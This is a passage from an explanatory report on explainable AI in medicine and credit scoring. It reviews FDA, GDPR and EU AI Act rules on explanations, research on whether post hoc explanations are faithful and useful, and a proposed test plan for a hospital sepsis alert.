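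The statute rests on the assumption that clinicians will not rely too much on a recommendation if they can review its basis. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and the experiments with clinicians do not consistently support the assumption. In Kayser and colleagues' study, written explanations of chest X-ray findings led to significant over-reliance, although all participants could examine the X-rays themselves. The statute concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer can meet the condition without measuring how clinicians respond.

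Many of the systems discussed so far could not use this exemption, however good their explanations. Software that analyses X-rays, brain scans or photographs of skin fails the first condition. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The San Diego sepsis alert predicts sepsis four hours ahead, so its list of top reasons would be unlikely to exempt it.

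The FDA reviews software that remains a device for safety and effectiveness, but does not generally require an explanation of each output. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*, which is also not binding. The principles describe transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. They emphasise giving users information that suits their needs, at the right point in their work. This concerns usefulness more than faithfulness, though the principles do not call for a trial of either. FDA researchers have proposed ways of scoring explanations, but these are not conditions of approval.

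### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. A recital, which is part of the law's non-binding introduction, mentions a right to an explanation, and scholars argued for years about whether the binding articles contained one.

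The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this argument on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision.

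The Court requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, adds that people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and the explanation as a whole. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A company could therefore fail to meet the requirement by disclosing too much, even if everything it disclosed was true.

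The judgment suggests that, for a credit profile, it may be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which can be true but omit a factor that raised the score, as with lactate in the sepsis example. The Court did not set a rule for choosing among the many changes that might have reversed a decision.

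Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Court does not require a company to give customers its algorithm. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. This could let an independent body compare an explanation with the underlying system, which the customer cannot do.

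Most clinical predictions fall outside this right as long as a clinician makes the decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. Having a person formally sign off on each refusal of credit may therefore not remove the duty to explain.

### The EU AI Act

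The AI Act places most of its transparency duties on the developers of high-risk systems, to help the organisations that use them ("deployers"). Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy, limitations, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

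Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examined the draft of this article and found no clear obligation to explain individual outputs. The final wording is very similar, so their reading still seems reasonable. A developer might comply with good documentation and validation results alone. If the developer adds a heatmap, the article sets no standard for its faithfulness.

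Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. This is close to requiring appropriate reliance. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but it does not require an experiment showing that they help overseers catch more errors.

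Only Article 86 entitles the person affected to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. This requires some faithfulness, because a bank could not truthfully call a score a minor consideration if the score had determined the result. But the deployer has to account for the decision as a whole, which is less specific than explaining what each input contributed to the model's output.

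The article covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring but not those for critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main effect on lending may be in cases where a loan officer decides with the help of a score and the GDPR right does not apply.

Medical devices usually count as high-risk because EU product law requires an outside body to assess them, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for this reason. A patient therefore has no right under this article to an explanation of a tumour classifier's output. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so Article 86 appears to cover them even if they are also medical devices. Whether a sepsis alert in an emergency department counts as triage could depend on whether staff use it to decide who is treated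 first.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so it is less clear when people can first rely on it.

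### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are a poor way to meet any of these duties when the provider and the recipient want different things. In what they call a cooperative context, such as developers debugging their own model, everyone benefits from an accurate explanation. In an adversarial context, the provider benefits from an explanation that the recipient cannot use against it. For example, a bank that has refused a loan wants to avoid giving the applicant grounds for a discrimination claim.

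Applicants need true explanations to contest a decision or do better next time, but a complex model has no single correct explanation. A provider such as a bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Each choice can be defensible and still change the explanation, so the provider can pick the combination that suits it, and an outsider has no clear basis for objecting. Providers can also deliberately manipulate explanations, but the argument holds even if they do not.

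Bordt and colleagues showed how much choice there is on standard datasets. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of complex model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations for the same patient could differ a lot. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels.

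These demonstrations are small, some show only selected cases, and they do not measure how often lenders exploit the choice. But the official US interpretation accepts two methods that can put different reasons first, which confirms the basic point.

Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis cooperative "to a degree". Software companies and doctors both want patients to do well, but their interests can diverge after a patient is harmed. The US exemption also gives developers a commercial reason to present an explanation as adequate. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post on the FDA guidance, supports the principle but expects the quality of explanations to vary in practice.

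#### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, the reference and the grouping of inputs before any applications arrive, so that a lender could not choose a convenient explanation for each applicant. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis shows that the purpose of a notice can justify part of such a rule, because a reference close to the approval line serves that purpose better. Some mathematically valid explanations are therefore more defensible than others.

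Even with a fixed explanation method, the lender would still choose the model, and it could pick whichever of two equally accurate models is less likely to produce explanations that include an embarrassing factor. The method's weaknesses would also affect every lender's explanations. Shapley shares, for example, can leave out a joint effect. A fixed method would make explanations consistent and easier to check, but a regulator would still have to test whether they are faithful.

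#### Access to the model and independent testing

An examiner who can run the model can check whether an explanation is consistent with it. Bordt and colleagues respond that such an examiner does not need the explanation, because they could test the model directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data of their own choosing. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

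This is convincing for detecting discrimination. Direct tests cover thousands of cases, and the lender does not choose the results. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with hospital tags also supports this approach, since adding the tag to X-rays revealed the shortcut more reliably than heatmaps did. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how many legally relevant properties an examiner could assess just by running a model.

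Testing is a less convincing substitute for notices to individual applicants, because applicants know things an examiner doesn't. If a notice lists late payments as a reason and the applicant has never paid late, the applicant can spot the error. An examiner could run the model many times without finding it. Independent testing is therefore the better way to deter discrimination, but applicants still need notices to correct mistakes. For that purpose, the examiner can test a stated reason by replacing the relevant entry and rerunning the model.

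Bordt and colleagues also propose using an interpretable-by-design model when society is unwilling to leave the provider this much discretion. They expect such models to be harder to misrepresent but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests are opposed. A points-based scorecard would remove the choice of attribution method, because everyone could see the points for each factor. The lender would still have chosen the factors, and a regulator would still have to decide which group's average to compare the applicant's points with.

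## What published studies test, and protocols that test both

No US or European rule requires developers to test an explanation both against the model and with people, so researchers and developers choose what to test. Counts of published papers show that machine learning researchers usually check explanations against the model and seldom try them out on people. Medical imaging researchers test with people more often, but they have mostly asked experts whether an explanation looks right, not measured whether it improves the experts' decisions.

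### How often researchers run each test

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study, so at least 33% did neither.

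The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is only about one check per question, so the error in any single figure is unknown. Still, the gap between 56% and 11% is probably too large to be a mistake. The count also records whether a paper claimed to run a test, not how good the test was, so a paper that used one of the unreliable deletion tests described earlier would still count as having tested faithfulness. Only 18% of the papers dealt with feature attribution, so many were not about explaining single predictions to users. The sample also did not include journals and conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

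*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for tests with people. The researchers found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations with people.

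The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues searched for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test" or "interview", but did not include "study" among those words, so they could have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "twelve radiologists". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. That would be about 3% of the 18,254 papers, although the two groups searched differently. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. They did not count faithfulness tests, so their result cannot show which test researchers prefer.

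Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. A third of the papers supported their methods only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. More than half used some quantitative evaluation, and about one in five tested their methods with users.

In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 papers published from 2017 to 2024 and found that 178 reported no validation of the explanations. Of the other 193, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 combined several methods (usually including expert feedback), 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge (the categories overlap slightly). The 10 papers with metrics mostly measured how good the model's predictions were, which doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful.

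| Review | Papers | Tests against the model | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from AI conferences | 58% used some quantitative evaluation | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from machine learning conferences | 56% claimed a faithfulness test | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | Not counted | 0.7% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | 3% used metrics, mostly of the predictions | 28% relied on experts or users, and another 20% combined methods |

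The percentages are not directly comparable. Nauta and colleagues count tests of properties other than faithfulness as quantitative evaluations, and the drop from 22% to 11% between the two conference samples may reflect different definitions. In cancer imaging, about three-quarters of the ultrasound and mammography studies validated their explanations in some way, compared with fewer than half of those using CT or MRI.

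### What the human checks measured

In the cancer imaging studies, experts typically judged whether an explanation seemed reasonable or matched how they would make the diagnosis. These judgments test plausibility, so they don't show whether an explanation is faithful or useful.

Gambetti and colleagues found a similar emphasis in clinical decision support. They reviewed only studies that involved people, 31 in all, so their review shows what such studies measure but not how common they are. Sixteen used surveys, five asked participants to think aloud while working, four used interviews, one used a focus group and five combined methods. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more.

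Clinicians' attitudes to the explained systems were positive in 20 of the 31 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. But explanations did harm in several of the experiments that measured decisions. Good systems may be more likely to be published, but if attitudes are never negative, measuring them is unlikely to identify a harmful explanation.

One of the 31 studies, by Kumar and colleagues, surveyed physicians about a sepsis model explained with LIME. The physicians agreed with 87% of the predictions, and in 69% of cases LIME's top features included at least two that they had picked themselves. Satisfaction was 78%. All three figures measure agreement or approval, and they would be the same if the model had reached its predictions through a shortcut.

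Clinicians' approval of explanations can rise as performance falls. When Gombolay and colleagues compared several forms of AI explanation for neurological disorders, clinicians rated decision trees the most explainable, but higher ratings were associated with worse performance. In Matthiesen and colleagues' study of dangerous heart rhythms, explanations raised clinicians' confidence without changing their decisions.

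Reviews outside medicine describe similar problems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or how well people and AI performed together. Only joint performance can show usefulness. According to Pičulin and colleagues, most of the user studies they analysed had no baseline or placebo explanation for comparison and did not closely resemble real use.

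Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked yes-or-no questions such as whether an explanation was "explainable". *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* (2025) also found that researchers often asked doctors imprecise questions and asked the same thing several times.

The choice of comparison matters even when a study measures satisfaction. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none, unless it is obviously false. If so, respondents to a survey that compares an explanation with no explanation will nearly always favour the explanation, whatever it contains.

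### Why few studies run both tests

Cost is the most obvious reason for the shortage of user studies. Gambetti and colleagues note that realistic tests with clinicians are expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and costly, though they describe this as anecdotal. Cost does not explain why faithfulness tests are rare in cancer imaging, since deleting parts of an image and rerunning the model requires no participants.

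A better explanation for that gap is that people do not know how to check faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used an explanation method. Fifteen said they had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. This uncertainty is understandable given the problems with faithfulness metrics described earlier.

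Asking an expert is much easier. A radiologist can see within seconds whether a heatmap covers a tumour, and some public datasets already include tumour outlines. In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used quantitative metrics and 4 had run user studies. Convenience also influenced their choice of explanation method. Of the respondents, 18 chose one because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it.

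The two kinds of test also come from different research communities. Machine learning conferences publish most of the work on faithfulness metrics, while experiments with users appear more often in human-computer interaction and medical journals. Rong and colleagues found that user studies of explanations drew little on cognitive science and psychology, where such experiments are routine. Developers and clinicians may also want different things. In Bienefeld and colleagues' study of a stroke-related prediction tool, developers cared more about whether they could interpret the model, while clinicians wanted its output to make clinical sense. Gambetti and colleagues found that researchers had asked clinicians for their views before building the system in only 12 of the 31 studies reviewed.

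Publication incentives probably contribute. Of the 617 conference papers, 77% proposed a new method, and a faithfulness score is a quick way to compare a new method with older ones. Pičulin and colleagues urge the AI community to give good user studies more credit, which implies that such studies now get too little. This evidence is indirect, because these reviews do not compare how often journals and conferences accept papers with and without user studies.

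Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to rely less on tests without human participants, because explanations exist to serve society's needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want more studies with people, but they consider faithfulness necessary for most explanations that claim to describe a model. The counts suggest that machine learning conference papers mostly need more user studies, whereas cancer imaging papers need tests of both faithfulness and decisions.

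### Five guidelines for clinical explanations

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, proposed a protocol that includes testing explanations against the model and checking them with doctors. They call faithfulness "truthfulness". They based the protocol on a study with 30 neurosurgeons, trial evaluations of explanation methods and earlier research. They also applied it to the 16 heatmap methods whose brain-scan results appear in an earlier section.

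| Guideline | Requirement | How to test it | Result for heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can read the explanation without technical knowledge | Show them sketches | Passed |
| Clinical relevance | It fits the way clinicians reason | Discuss sketches or prototypes with them | Partly passed |
| Truthfulness | It reflects how the model decided | Remove features in order of importance, or use artificial data with a known answer | Failed |
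| Informative plausibility | It looks more sensible when the prediction is right than when it is wrong | Compare plausibility for right and wrong predictions | Failed |
| Computational efficiency | It is ready in time | Time it | Mostly passed |

A developer uses two of the guidelines, understandability and clinical relevance, to choose a form of explanation, such as a heatmap or similar cases, and the other three to choose a method of producing it. Heatmaps only partly met the clinical relevance guideline because they show a location without describing what is wrong there. The neurosurgeons found the highlighted areas puzzling even when the areas matched their own knowledge.

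This protocol requires truthfulness to come before plausibility, because an unfaithful explanation that looks odd can lead doctors to reject a correct prediction, and one that looks sensible can convince them of a wrong one. Jin and colleagues therefore test plausibility but do not try to maximise it.

They also tried the methods on a second task, detecting torn cartilage in knee scans. For every method they could test this way, removing the features it ranked highest lowered the model's performance no more than removing features at random. This included the methods that had done well on the brain scans. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a method that passed for one type of scan will pass for another.

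The neurosurgeons' ratings of the heatmaps show why a few expert opinions are a weak test. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.009, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa can understate agreement on rating scales because it treats a 6 and a 7 as complete disagreement. A second measure gave 0.53, still below the usual threshold of 0.67.

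Some methods were too slow for urgent work. Grad-CAM took less than a second per brain scan, LIME more than seven minutes, and one method based on Shapley values about 37 minutes.

However, the protocol does not require measuring decisions. Informative plausibility shows whether doctors could use an explanation to spot errors, not whether they do. It also leaves out explanations that help in other ways, such as by drawing attention to a finding the doctor had missed.

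### The FDA researchers' scorecard

The scorecard by Lago and colleagues includes usefulness. Its first part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developer tested it. The second part reports results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. One way to assess usefulness is to have medical professionals do a task with and without the explanation.

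Lago and colleagues tried the scorecard on two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using 150 artificial mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known position. To test consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better on fidelity, and also on plausibility because its heatmaps overlapped more with the lesions. No clinicians took part, so the case study covers only the first three criteria and does not show whether either method would help a radiologist.

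Some of the tests need stricter controls. A program that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly consistent, but its highlights would contain no information about the model. In one fidelity example, the researchers removed a heatmap's brightest region, and the heatmap changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. They counted this result in the heatmap's favour, but under the deletion tests described earlier, an unchanged prediction would count against it.

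The two protocols differ mainly in the order of their tests. Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, which can screen out a faithful heatmap that exposes a faulty model. Jin and colleagues use the reverse order, which avoids this problem. Neither protocol sets a general pass mark, and Lago and colleagues say developers must justify one for each application.

### A test plan for one hospital model

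Suppose a hospital is considering a sepsis alert like the one in San Diego. It gives nurses a risk score and three reasons, and one alert in five is right. Nurses would use the reasons when deciding whether to call a doctor, and a safety committee would use them to investigate mistakes. The hospital can run the model on stored records. Combining the two protocols with the trial design described earlier gives the following plan:

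1. Validate the model on the hospital's own recent patients, including how many sepsis cases it misses. If it is not accurate enough, stop here.
2. Write down what the three reasons claim and what result would count as a pass. The claim might be that the score would have stayed below the alert threshold if all three values had been ordinary for similar patients.
3. Test that claim on 200 correct and 200 false alerts. Replace the three named values with values from similar patients who had no alert, and rerun the model. As controls, do the same with three random inputs and with three inputs named for another patient with a similar score. Repeat the test with another way of choosing the replacement values.
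4. Ask several nurses who do not know the outcomes whether the reasons for these 400 alerts make sense. If the reasons look equally sensible for correct and false alerts, nurses cannot use them to tell the two apart.
5. Run a trial with stored cases. Randomly assign nurses to see the alert alone, the alert with its real reasons, or the alert with a placebo explanation. Record how often they call a doctor for correct and for false alerts, and how long they take.
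6. Test the committee's use separately. Ask the vendor to train a copy of the model with a planted shortcut, such as an artificial code in the records of sepsis patients. See whether committee members identify the shortcut more often with the reasons than without them, and whether they wrongly suspect the normal model.

The placebo in the fifth step could list three reasons from another patient's alert, using only measurements that are in this patient's chart but not on the real list. These reasons would sound medical, unlike the obviously irrelevant details in the fraud experiment. Stored cases are safer than live ones because false reasons could harm real patients.

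A poor result in the fourth step should not stop the trial, because the reasons might still help nurses notice an abnormal value. Failure in the third step need not stop it either, but would rule out using the reasons for investigations.

The trial would have to be much larger than most of those published. Suppose nurses call a doctor for 50% of false alerts when they see the alert alone, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40%. By the standard formula, each group needs about 385 false alerts. If one alert in five is correct, each group would also include about 96 correct alerts, for a total of 481 decisions per group and about 1,440 in all. This is roughly as many alerts as San Diego had in six months. In practice, the trial would need even more, because decisions by the same nurse are not independent.

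Even this trial could miss a serious harm. If the rate at which nurses respond to real sepsis fell from 90% to 75%, a trial with 96 correct alerts per group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall to 85% with the same probability would take about 680 correct alerts per group. The hospital could add more sepsis cases, but nurses would then see correct alerts more often than they do at work, which might change how they respond.

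The results would justify different uses of the reasons:

| Faithfulness test | Nurses' decisions with the reasons | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Better than with the alert alone or the placebo | Show the reasons to nurses |
| Passed | Better than with the alert alone, but no better than with the placebo | Try a simple reminder to check the chart instead |
| Passed | No better than with the alert alone, or worse | Leave the reasons out of the alert |
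| Failed | Better than with the alert alone or the placebo | Show them only as findings to check, labelled as possibly not the model's reasons |
| Failed | No better than with the alert alone or the placebo, or worse | Remove them |

In the first three rows, the safety committee could still use the reasons if its members had also identified the planted shortcut. In the fourth row, the hospital would need to test the label with nurses before relying on the trial's result, because the label might change how they respond.

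A result of "no better" should count only if the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement. Otherwise the hospital has not learned whether the reasons help, and the sensible default is to show the alert alone while collecting more data.

The hospital can repeat the faithfulness test after every software update, since the test requires only stored records and computing time. Repeating the trial each time would be impractical, so the hospital can instead track how often nurses respond to correct and false alerts in daily work, and run a new trial if either rate changes.
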